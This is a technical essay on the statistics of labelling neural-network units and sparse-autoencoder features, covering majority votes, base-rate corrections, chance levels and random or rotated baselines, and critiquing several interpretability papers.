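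A case this extreme is unlikely in a network that has learned its super-classes well. A high activation in the flower group raises the flower score, so training discourages it for apples. Milder cases are more plausible, especially between super-classes that the network often confuses. The danger is greater in an ordinary classifier whose units an experimenter assigns to super-classes after training, because nothing in its training would have kept a "flower" unit from responding to fruit.

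In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) restrict the names in a similar way but allow for the possibility that none fits. They train networks to discover finer concepts within broad, labelled ones, and compare each discovery only with names that belong under the same broad concept. A match must have a ROC-AUC above 0.7. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the named thing ranks above a randomly chosen example of anything else, and guessing would give 0.5.

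Discoveries without a match stay unnamed, which is safer than giving every unit its most common label. However, Hill and colleagues also leave these unmatched discoveries out of the evaluation. Their average score of 0.84 on a collection of bird photographs therefore covers only the discoveries that matched a name, and readers can't tell from it how many went unmatched.

### Comparing the vote with a supervised network

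A comparison between named units and a 100-way classifier is fair only if each is given the true super-class or neither is. Li and colleagues say that they masked units when choosing the names, but they don't say whether they also masked units when scoring the names. They also don't mention giving AlexNet the super-class.

Li and colleagues state a chance level of 20%, which suggests masked scoring because it assumes a choice among five sub-classes. The control network's result on the small ImageNet set suggests otherwise. Each sub-class there has 50 test pictures. If the experimenter names and scores the units on the same pictures, with masking both times, at least 50 pictures in each super-class must be classified correctly. Giving every unit in the group the same name would get 50 right, and giving each unit its most frequent label can't do worse. Across the ten super-classes, that is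 at least 500 of the 3,300 pictures, or about 15%, but the control network scored 9.83%. Li and colleagues must therefore have scored without masking or used some other procedure that they don't describe.

At least one of their two broader conclusions therefore rests on an unsuitable comparison:

- If they masked during scoring, AlexNet had a harder task than the competing units. Its accuracy would have been higher than 50.31% with the same help.
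- If they didn't mask during scoring, the comparison with AlexNet is fairer, but a chance level based on five candidates is too high.

Choosing between masked and unmasked scoring could easily change the main result by several percentage points. Suppose 43.96% is a masked score and the network identifies the super-class correctly 82% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the unmasked score would be about 36%.

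Even with the same rules for both networks, AlexNet is a weak standard of comparison because it is an older and less accurate design. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) reports 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the design that Li and colleagues used, when trained on all 100 sub-class labels. That is nearly 36 points above the competing units. The units reached a little over half that accuracy, which is interesting for a network that never trained on sub-class labels but isn't close to supervised learning.

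The names also had an advantage that AlexNet lacked, since Li and colleagues chose them using the sub-class labels of the test pictures.

Grcić and colleagues make a better-matched comparison. At test time, FALCON chooses among all 100 sub-classes without being told the super-class. They score it using the best one-to-one assignment between its outputs and the real sub-classes. By this measure, FALCON scores 59.6%, compared with 74.5% for a network of the same type trained on the sub-class labels.

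FALCON needed more than super-class labels to reach that accuracy. Its network first trained on unlabelled pictures. Its later training also encouraged confident answers that agreed for similar pictures, and an even spread of pictures over the 100 sub-classes. Accuracy fell to 22.9% without the term for confident, consistent answers, and to 18.7% without the term for an even spread. The second result is relevant to group softmax, which has no term to stop all of a super-class's pictures from going to one unit.

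### Why an experimenter might still use masking

Li and colleagues asked whether a network trained on super-classes also separates the sub-classes within them, and masking suits that question. If the network mistakes a tulip for a lobster, it has failed at the task it was trained for, and the mistake reveals little about whether it can tell tulips from roses. Masking removes such mistakes from the score, leaving only confusions between sub-classes of the same super-class.

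Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer made the same choice without using a vote. For each sub-class, they measured how well a unit separates it from the rest of its super-class. For rockets, which belong to "vehicles 2", the measure is

selectivity = (mean for rockets − mean for other vehicles 2) ÷ (standard deviation for rockets + standard deviation for other vehicles 2)

where the means and standard deviations describe the unit's totals before the activation function. This restricts the pictures rather than the units, so any unit in the network can turn out to be the most selective for rockets.

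In the network with 82.31% accuracy, one unit gradually came to separate rockets from the rest of "vehicles 2" during training. The network had no competing groups and no units set aside for sub-classes, so ordinary training can sometimes produce such a unit. Few other sub-classes had a unit that separated them nearly as clearly, and the weaker result for rays, a kind of fish, was more typical. The most selective of roughly two thousand units will also look somewhat selective by luck, and Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured selectivity on the training pictures.

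Their selectivity measure tended to be higher for networks that classified new pictures more accurately. Across 192 combinations of training settings, the average rank correlation between selectivity and test accuracy was 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1.

They also found a practical reason to look within one super-class at a time. Another of their measures compared a unit's variation within a class with its variation over the whole collection. This measure dropped sharply in the penultimate layer, probably because the network gathers each class into a tight cluster there. The measures that used only pictures from one super-class didn't have this problem. In the penultimate layer, where experimenters most often name units, large differences between super-classes can therefore hide smaller differences within them.

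When a unit's selectivity is measured within a limited group of classes, its label should name that group. The rocket unit separates rockets from four other kinds of vehicle, but the selectivity measure doesn't include its response to bottles or skyscrapers, which have a similar shape. "Rocket, among vehicles 2" is therefore clumsier but more accurate than "rocket unit". To justify the shorter label, an experimenter would also have to measure the unit's response to pictures from the other 19 super-classes.

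## Why common labels win the vote

Li and colleagues used two test collections, each with the same number of pictures for every sub-class. Many probing sets are less even, and the vote then favours the labels with the most pictures. A unit can be labelled "dog" even though it responds far more readily to foxes, because the probing set contains so many dogs.

### Bayes' rule applied to votes

Take an invented probing set of 10,000 pictures, and a unit that is active for some of the foxes, some of the dogs and nothing else:

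| | Foxes | Dogs | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 200 | 4,000 | 5,800 | 10,000 |
| Unit active | 120 | 200 | 0 | 320 |
| Coverage | 60% | 5% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Share of votes | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 100% |

The label "dog" wins with 62.5% of the votes, even though the unit is twelve times as likely to be active for a fox as for a dog.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects the last two rows:

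share of votes = coverage × base rate ÷ share of all pictures that activate the unit

The base rate is the share of the probing set that carries the label, which is 2% for foxes and 40% for dogs. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.02 ÷ 0.032 = 37.5% for foxes and 0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.032 = 62.5% for dogs. The last term is the same for every label, so only coverage and base rate affect which label wins:

fox votes ÷ dog votes = (60% ÷ 5%) × (2% ÷ 40%) = 12 × 1/20 = 0.6

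Coverage is 12 times as high for foxes as for dogs, but the set has 20 times as many pictures of dogs, so "dog" wins the vote. "Fox" would win if the set had fewer than 2,400 pictures of dogs.

The formula holds for the top-k rule if "active" means being among the unit's k strongest inputs, and for the single-vote rule if "active" means that the unit responds more strongly than every other unit. The average rule avoids the problem because it averages over each label's own pictures, however many there are.

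### Correcting for label frequency

The simplest correction is to use the same number of pictures for each label. If the experimenter keeps the 200 foxes and picks 200 dogs at random, the unit should be active for about ten of those dogs, and "fox" gets roughly 92% of the votes. This leaves 3,800 dog pictures unused, and no label can have more pictures than the rarest one. Counting each dog's vote as one-twentieth of a fox's vote has the same effect and uses every picture.

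The experimenter can also skip the vote and compare coverage directly, which gives 60% for foxes and 5% for dogs.

A third correction is *lift*, a label's share of the votes divided by its base rate. It is 37.5 ÷ 2 = 18.75 for foxes and 62.5 ÷ 40 = 1.56 for dogs. A lift of 1 means the label is as common among the votes as in the whole probing set.

All three corrections rank a unit's labels in the same order, apart from sampling error. By Bayes' rule, lift equals coverage divided by the share of all pictures that activate the unit, and that share is the same for every label. Lift adds a baseline for judging coverage. Even when coverage is only 5%, a lift of 1.56 means that the unit is active for dogs 1.56 times as often as for the average picture.

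Lift is less useful for comparing units with different labels, because its maximum is 1 divided by the label's base rate. That maximum is 50 for foxes and only 2.5 for dogs, so a perfect dog detector would have a much lower lift than the example unit has for foxes.

A high lift doesn't guarantee high purity either. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues re-expressed the activations of a small language model as features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, a lift of about 620. When the feature was only barely active, the lift was still about 190, but only 25% of the tokens were Arabic. The feature also missed some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-", which activated another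 feature.

### Pointwise mutual information

Some automatic labelling tools use the logarithm of lift, called *pointwise mutual information* or PMI:

PMI = log(share of votes) − log(base rate)

With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is 4.2 for foxes and 0.6 for dogs. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, but it makes it easy to apply only part of the correction:

weighted PMI = log(share of votes) − λ × log(base rate)

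Setting λ to 0 gives the plain vote, and setting it to 1 gives the same ranking as lift.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) uses weighted PMI in MILAN, a tool that writes a phrase for each unit. One model estimates how likely a person is to use a given phrase for the 15 pictures that activate the unit most strongly. A second model estimates how likely a person is to use that phrase for units in general, and this probability replaces the base rate. MILAN therefore corrects for how often people use a phrase, but not directly for how many pictures in the probing set match it.

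With the full correction, MILAN tended to produce garbled phrases, because the correction penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore set λ to 0.2 and applied the correction only to 50 phrases that the first model rated as likely. They compared the results with people's descriptions of units in four networks. The correction improved the match in all four, raising text similarity scores of around 0.3 by between 0.01 and 0.08.

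*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) estimates a label's base rate differently, by averaging how well the label fits the pictures that activate each unit in the layer most strongly. It measures fit with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, so it doesn't need labelled pictures. If the layer has many dog units, "dog" gets a larger penalty, even when the probing set contains few dogs.

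They tested their method on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit's correct name is its class. One version, with λ = 0.6, named 87% of the units correctly. Another, with λ = 1 and a more gradual cut-off for counting a picture as strong, named 95% correctly. They didn't test either version without the correction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction helped.

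Oikarinen and colleagues later compared different measures on units with known labels, testing how well each measure ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, purity averaged 0.67, while coverage and weighted PMI both averaged 0.80.

The problem also affects explanations of language models. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call it "frequency bias" in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*. A long text may have one topic but many common phrases, so a feature's strongest inputs tend to show repeated phrases even if the feature also responds to the topic. Wu and colleagues instead use mutual information to choose words from a fixed vocabulary, which lists each word once however often people use it. Their explanations used more varied words and described topics better than those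 from the other methods they tested.

### How rare labels win by accident

Dividing by the base rate causes the opposite error when a label has very few pictures. Suppose two of the 5,800 other pictures show badgers, and the unit happens to be active for one of them. "Badger" gets one vote out of 321, but its coverage is 50% and its lift is 15.6, close to the 18.7 for foxes. If the set had only one badger picture and the unit were active for it, "badger" would have a lift of 31 and become the unit's name.

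Such accidents are likely when there are many rare labels. A unit that is active for a random 3.2% of pictures has a 6% chance of being active for at least one of two badger pictures. With 100 labels of two pictures each, about six would get a lift above 15 by luck.

Applying only part of the correction reduces this risk. The table shows the share of votes divided by the base rate to the power λ, which gives the same ranking as weighted PMI:

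| λ | Fox | Dog | Badger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain vote) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (lift) | 18.7 | 1.6 | 15.6 |

With λ at 0.2 or 0.6, "fox" beats "dog" and also beats "badger" by a wide margin. But 0.2 is barely enough, since "dog" wins whenever λ is below 0.17. The best value depends on the labels and the network. Hernandez and colleagues chose 0.2 to get readable phrases, and Oikarinen and Weng chose 0.6 because it worked best for the output units of one network. Neither choice is a good reason to use the same value elsewhere.

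Researchers who name groups of documents face the same problem. Stanford NLP's *Cluster labeling* recommends choosing terms that distinguish one group from the others, but penalizing rare terms because they may not represent the whole group. An experimenter labelling units could simply leave out labels with too few pictures.

A gentler option is to add the same number of imaginary pictures to every label and assume that these activate the unit at its average rate. With 50 imaginary pictures per label, coverage falls from 50% to 5% for badgers but only from 60% to 49% for foxes. The two real badger pictures now have little effect on the estimate, which is reasonable because two pictures are too few to measure coverage.

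### Splitting and merging labels

A label's base rate also depends on how fine the categories are. Suppose the 4,000 dogs are labelled by breed instead, with 100 pictures for each of 40 breeds, and the unit is active for five dogs of each breed. Each breed gets only five votes, so "fox" now wins with 120, although the unit and the pictures are the same.

Merging several labels adds up their votes but averages their coverage. The merged label gets at least as many votes as any of its parts, but its coverage and lift can't be higher than the highest among its parts. If the list includes both broad and narrow categories, the plain vote favours the broad ones and lift favours the narrow ones. In the original example, a "canine" label covering both foxes and dogs would get all the votes, but its lift would be only 2.4.

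This effect can be large in ImageNet, where over 10% of the pictures show dogs. Oikarinen and Weng count 118 dog-breed units in the output layer of an ImageNet classifier. The standard 1,000 classes separate dogs into breeds, with no general "dog" class, as Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*. They used a coarser list of 308 everyday labels, such as "dog", that covers the same classes.

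If all classes are the same size, merging 118 breeds gives "dog" 118 times the base rate of a single class. "Dog" would beat any single-class label unless the unit's coverage for that class was more than 118 times its coverage for dogs. With separate breed labels, the single-class label would beat every breed if the unit's coverage for that class was higher than its coverage for any breed.

The right level of detail for a label may depend on how the network was trained. Peterson and colleagues compared networks trained on the two lists by mapping each one's last hidden layer in two dimensions. Dogs formed one tight cluster in the network trained on everyday labels, but several clusters in the one trained on the 1,000 classes. "Dog" might therefore be a sensible name for a unit in the first network but too broad for one in the second.

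Splitting a label can also show that the leading name is wrong. Suppose the 200 dogs that activate the unit all belong to two fox-like breeds with 100 pictures each. The unit's coverage is then 100% for both breeds and 60% for foxes. The unit may respond to something all three kinds of animal share, such as pointed ears, which neither "fox" nor "dog" describes well.

Purity and coverage are poor guides to how broad a label should be. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by changing the correct labels of known units. When they doubled the size of a label by adding random pictures, purity didn't fall for any unit. When they removed the label from a random half of its pictures, coverage fell for only 46% of units.

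The F1 score, which combines purity and coverage, fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. It can be calculated from three counts:

F1 = 2 × active pictures with the label ÷ (all active pictures + all pictures with the label)

With the two badgers included, F1 is 0.46 for "fox", 0.14 for "canine", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.006 for "badger". In this example, choosing the label with the highest F1 gives "fox" rather than the common label "dog", the overly broad "canine" or the accidental "badger".

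### When to use the raw counts

Someone who sees the unit become active may only want to know what is in the picture. If the pictures have the same mix of labels as the probing set, "dog" is the best guess, because it will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for "fox". Correcting for base rates would make the guess worse.

The majority label depends on how common each animal is in the pictures. Suppose 10% of the pictures from a set of wildlife cameras show foxes and 1% show dogs. If coverage stays at 60% for foxes and 5% for dogs, and the unit still ignores everything else, 99% of the pictures that activate it will show foxes. In an app for pet owners, where 0.1% of pictures show foxes and 60% show dogs, 98% of the pictures that activate it will show dogs. If an experimenter publishes the coverage for each label, other people can make this calculation for their own pictures.

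Balanced probing sets can make a unit look more specific than it will be in use. Suppose a language-model unit is active for 95% of the words in titles and 0.1% of other words. If half the words in the probing set come from titles, the unit's purity is 99.9%. In ordinary text where only one word in 2,000 is part of a title, purity falls to about 32%.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of research paper titles. Yet in the raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles. Most text is nothing like a title, so a random sample of other text can easily miss a rare kind that also activates the neuron.

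## What units with no meaning would score

Balancing the labels removes one distortion, but every unit that receives a picture still gets a name from the vote, even if it doesn't distinguish between the labels. The accuracy of those names means little without a chance level, which is the score that units carrying no information would get under the same procedure. This chance level is often higher than researchers assume.

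### The lowest possible score

Suppose an experimenter names the units and scores the names on the same pictures. If K labels share a unit's votes, the winning label gets at least the average share, 1/K. This is true of every unit, so the names must be right for at least 1/K of the pictures. In a masked vote with five sub-classes per super-class, accuracy can't fall below 20%, however bad the units are.

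Uneven labels raise this floor to the share of the most common label. In the invented probing set with the foxes, 40% of the pictures show dogs, so the floor is 40%.

### What a random vote scores

Units that carry no information usually score above the floor, because each is named after whichever label happens to be most common among its pictures. Suppose a super-class has five units and five sub-classes of 100 pictures each, and every picture is assigned to one of the units at random. Each unit gets about 20 pictures from each sub-class, with a standard deviation of 4. The largest of a unit's five counts averages 24.7, so the names are right for about 123 of the 500 pictures, or 25% rather than 20%.

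Luck has a larger effect when there are fewer pictures:

| Pictures per sub-class | Average accuracy of a random vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 500 | 22% |

For K equally common labels, U units and n pictures per label, a good approximation is

chance level ≈ 1/K + (c/K) × √((U − 1) ÷ n)

where c is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.16 when K is 5. The approximation is poor when units get only one or two votes per label.

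Adding units also raises the chance level, which reaches 100% when every picture has its own unit. With 20 units instead of five, and still 100 pictures per sub-class, a random vote scores about 30%.

Units with no meaning can score far above chance in an ordinary layer. Suppose each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-100 were assigned at random to one of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, and each unit were named after the most common label among its pictures. Each unit would get about five pictures, usually with five different labels, so its name would usually match only one of them. The names would be right for about 23% of the pictures, compared with 1% for a random guess among the 100 labels.

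### Chance levels in the 2016 experiment

Li and colleagues used the test pictures to name their units and gave 20% as the chance level for CIFAR-100. If they also scored the names by masking units on those pictures, 20% is the lowest possible score, and a random vote would score about 24.7%. The competing units' 43.96% would still be 19 points above that, so the main result would hold, but by less than the published 24 points.

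The control network, which had no competition between units, scored 22.47%. This is slightly below the level calculated for a random vote that spreads the pictures evenly over the five units. Units with no information would score about 22% if one unit in each group took 90% of the votes and the other four shared the rest. However, three scores between 20% and 24.7% could not have a standard deviation as large as the reported 3.26, so at least one of the three control networks probably separated some sub-classes.

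The small ImageNet set is harder to explain. It has ten super-classes of different sizes, and Li and colleagues calculated a chance level of 17.33% by averaging 1/K over them. This gives every super-class equal weight, although larger ones have more pictures. For example, if one super-class had two sub-classes and another had ten, their method would give (50% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 30%. But someone guessing at random within the right super-class would be right for only 2/12 of the pictures, or 17%.

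When scores are weighted by pictures, the floor for a fully masked vote is 15.15%, the 500 out of 3,300 calculated earlier, and a random vote would score about 22%. The control network's 9.83% is about 324 pictures, roughly 176 fewer than the floor.

Li and colleagues don't explain the figure, so any explanation is an inference from the arithmetic. There are at least three possibilities:

- **They scored without masking.** A picture would then count as wrong whenever the network put it in the wrong super-class. To bring a random vote down from 22% to 9.83%, the network would have to choose the right super-class only about 45% of the time. That would be surprisingly poor, since the AlexNet-style network chose the right *sub-class* 47% of the time. But if one unit took nearly all the votes in each group, the masked score would be close to 15%, and a super-class accuracy of about 65% would be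 enough.
- **They averaged over units instead of pictures.** If empty units counted as zero, a network that used few of its units could score below the floor.
- **The code or the table contains a mistake.**

Units with no information would still average about 15% if they were named on separate pictures, so naming them that way wouldn't explain the figure. A one-to-one assignment wouldn't explain it either, because the score averaged over all such assignments is exactly 15.15%, and the best assignment can't score below the average.

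Units with no information should score close to chance, not far below it, so the control network's 17.33% does not support Li and colleagues' interpretation that no sub-class concepts had emerged in that network. It is also not a reliable baseline for the competing units' 35.40%.

### Naming and scoring on different pictures

Johnson's remedy is to name the units on one set of data and score them on another, which removes the advantage of luck. If the experimenter uses half the pictures for each step, a chance surplus of roses in the first half does not predict a surplus in the second. If the labels are equally common, an uninformative unit's name will be right for 1/K of its new pictures on average, however many units there are. The random vote among ResNet-50's 2,048 units would then score about 1% instead of 23%.

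Splitting the pictures leaves fewer votes for choosing each name, so more of the names will be wrong. The experimenter can swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two scores, which at least uses every picture for scoring. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per sub-class, so an easier solution there is to name the units on those and keep all the test pictures for scoring.

The two sets should also not share nearly identical photographs, because a unit that responds to one particular scene would then keep a label it got by chance.

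### Shuffling the labels

An experimenter can also measure the chance level directly by breaking the link between pictures and labels:

1. Record which unit each picture votes for.
2. Shuffle the sub-class labels among the pictures.
3. Name and score the units by the original rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

This keeps the number of units, the number of pictures and the uneven spread of votes, so it needs no formula. It would have shown that the chance level for the small ImageNet set was at least 15.15% if the scoring was masked.

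Twenty shuffles are enough for a basic test. The real score has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating all 20 by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the general rule that B random repetitions can't yield a p-value below 1/(B + 1). The network doesn't need to run again, because the votes stay the same.

In a masked vote, the experimenter must shuffle labels only within each super-class. If the experimenter shuffled all 100 sub-class labels of CIFAR-100 together, the 500 flower pictures would carry labels such as "tank" and "lobster", with about five pictures per label. A flower unit with 100 votes would typically give about four to the winning label, so the shuffled score would be about 4%. Any masked vote would beat that, because a super-class has only five sub-classes and the winning label therefore gets at least 20% of the votes.

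Shuffling tests only whether the votes are related to the labels. Sunflowers are mostly yellow and roses often red, so a unit that responds only to redness could easily score higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The test rules out luck as the source of a name, but it can't show that the unit responds to roses rather than to their colour, or that training contributed to that response.

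### Picking the best of many units

A high score is more likely to arise by chance when an experimenter searches a whole layer and reports the best unit. If none of 2,048 units carries any information about roses and the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, about 102 will pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration of this problem in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard software, they found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because they had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the demonstration with an untrained language model whose weights are random. Several combinations of the model's activations correlated significantly, at the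 usual 5% level, with whether a film review was positive.

The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2,048 units, each would have to pass at 0.0024%, and an experimenter using shuffled labels would need about 41,000 shuffles to reach a p-value that small. Repeating the search after each shuffle requires far fewer shuffles. The experimenter scores every unit each time, records only the best score, and compares the real best score with these shuffled best scores. Twenty shuffles are again enough for a basic test. If the experimenter also searched over labels or cut-offs, every shuffle must repeat those searches too.

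A well-known face detector shows what a search can find besides luck. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, without any labels. They then looked for a unit that could tell faces from other things in 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 cut-offs and kept the one with the highest accuracy, and then they reported the best unit. They ran the same search for human bodies and cats:

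| | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

An accuracy of 81.7% looks much less impressive compared with these baselines than with 50%. Answering "no" every time gives 64.8%, and almost any unit can match that with a high enough cut-off.

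The simple filters are the most informative baseline. Each was a random patch from the training pictures, and its activation measured how closely a test picture resembled that patch. Le and colleagues chose the best filter and its cut-off on the test pictures, as they did for the trained units. The trained face unit scored 7.7 points higher than the best filter, and the units for bodies and cats were ahead by similar margins.

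Luck explains very little of the best filter's 74.0%. With 37,000 test pictures, even a search over 100,000 useless filters would add at most about a percentage point to the 64.8% baseline. Some of the patches must have resembled faces closely enough to be useful. Choosing the filter on one half of the pictures and scoring it on the other would hardly change the result. A held-out test removes units that scored well by luck, but not those that match a label for a simple reason, such as responding to a pale oval in the middle of the picture.

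Le and colleagues also removed the training pictures in which a face-detection program found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter. This is good evidence that the original unit outperformed the filter because the training data contained faces. Shuffling the labels or testing on held-out pictures could not have established this.

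### Rotating the units

Another kind of baseline keeps everything the layer has learned but changes which numbers count as units. In a layer with 256 units, each picture's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with 256 axes. Rotating the axes gives 256 new coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. This loses no information, because the next layer can rotate the axes back and produce the same answers.

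Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used this to test two explanations for why so many units match human concepts. One was that almost any direction in the space matches some concept, so the units aren't special. Earlier researchers had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The other was that training aligns individual units with concepts.

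They rotated a 256-channel layer of a network trained to recognise scenes and labelled the new units by their usual method, which compares where each unit is active with hand-drawn outlines of labelled things. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original ones, and the number fell less when the rotation was smaller. This favours the second explanation, at least for this method and these networks.

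Rotation removed labels but barely changed the scene classifier's accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues retrained its later layers on each version of the activations, accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore perform well without units that are easy to name.

The rotated units still matched a fifth as many concepts as the originals. A researcher who reports that a layer contains 50 kinds of detector should therefore compare that number with the count after rotation, not with zero. Rotation can't show whether a particular label is right, and it doesn't test whether the concepts came from training, because the rotated units are combinations of trained ones.

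A majority vote needs a slightly different test because it names every unit that gets a picture, so rotation won't necessarily reduce the number of names. The experimenter would have to compare how accurate the names are on held-out pictures before and after rotation. Looking only at a unit's strongest pictures can also be misleading. Some of the rotated units that Zhou and colleagues examined, including one for heads, looked consistent in their strongest pictures but matched the concept less well across the whole collection.

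The test doesn't suit the group-softmax network either. Its super-class scores depend on the highest activation in each group, so rotating the units changes the network's outputs.

### Untrained networks

To find out what training contributes, an experimenter can label the units of a network with the same design but random weights. Random weights can still produce useful image features. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites earlier work in which a classifier built on the features of an untrained convolutional layer did about as well as fully trained networks on some visual tasks. A random filter still responds differently to light and dark areas, or to edges at different angles, and those differences are related to what the picture shows.

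That finding concerns many features combined. Single units did much worse in Le and colleagues' networks, where the best untrained unit beat always answering "no" by only 2.2 points at detecting faces. The baseline for a named unit should therefore be the best single unit of an untrained network, found by the same search.

Li and colleagues didn't report results for an untrained network. Their control network had learned the super-classes, so it shows what competition added, but not how much of the 43.96% a network could get from simple differences in colour and shape. Testing an untrained network with the same five-unit groups, named and masked in the same way, would help to estimate that share.

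### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work on random baselines concerns language models and uses *sparse autoencoders*, which are the second networks that re-express a model's activations as features. A sparse autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values, z, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction, d, for each feature and uses them to rebuild the original list:

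x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

The autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately with few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then have one clear meaning, even when the model's own units have several. A feature gives one number per input, so researchers can name it the same way as any other unit. There are usually too many features to name by hand, so a language model reads the text that most activates a feature and proposes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the feature's *interpretability score* measures how good those predictions are.

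Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the model having learned anything. They took language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

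In another version of the experiment, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token with new random numbers every time it appeared. The scores fell to about the level of guessing. A high score therefore requires a consistent relationship between the text and the feature, but an untrained model can provide one.

The likely reason is that random networks preserve structure that is already in their input. If an input is a sum of a few directions,

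x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

then multiplying it by any fixed matrix of weights, W, gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions change, but the same few values of z describe the result. A sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them whether or not W came from training. Real networks also contain steps other than multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with such steps can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

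This is also the main reply to the finding. A feature of a random model that is active only for the word "nature" can be named accurately, and a language model can easily predict when it will be active. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter argued that such single-token features explain the similar scores, because they are the easiest kind to describe. Another blamed the evaluation method and expected the features of random models to be much worse.

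Heap and colleagues found evidence for that difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They also discuss earlier work on chess-playing models, which found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. An important chess idea such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it is less likely to be present in the raw input.

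The random baseline therefore undermines the inference that a model with a high average score has learned the features. The names may still be right, and trained models may still have learned features. For a rose unit, the equivalent questions are how much better its name fits than the best name in an untrained network, and whether it still fits when colour can't separate the roses from the other flowers.

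### Autoencoders with random parts

The autoencoder itself can also produce features that look meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions:

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can move them only a limited distance.
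- A *frozen encoder* has random weights that never change, although it can still learn how strong its input must be before a feature becomes active.

The reported interpretability scores were 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, where guessing would give 0.50. Each feature was scored on predictions about 100 passages, half of which activated it. On a test that uses the best single feature to detect a concept such as a profession or a language, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

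Whether these scores "match" depends on how much they vary by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same tests five times on one unchanged autoencoder, with different random choices each time. From the variation, he calculated that a difference between two single-run scores is reliable only if it reaches 0.016 for interpretability or 0.035 for detecting a concept with one feature. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability is small but probably real, while the 0.03 gap in concept detection could be noise. The thresholds come from a different autoencoder, so they are only a guide.

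In the version that came closest on interpretability, with a score of 0.88, the decoder was only partly random. It was soft-frozen, meaning that each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This let a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. At that angle, the component perpendicular to the starting direction equals 60% of the vector's length, and training determines where that component points. The encoder was trained without restriction.

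The encoder matters more for naming because it determines which inputs activate a feature, while the decoder determines what the feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. With the decoder frozen, the autoencoder can therefore still learn the activation patterns from which features get their names. A high interpretability score for this version is evidence that the score is a poor measure of the decoder's directions, but it doesn't show that random activation patterns are easy to name.

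The frozen encoder is the better test of that, and its results were much weaker, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. This broadly agrees with the rotation test, in which random directions matched concepts much less often than the network's own units did. Both tests used activations from trained networks, so neither shows how much of the result came from training and how much was already in the data.

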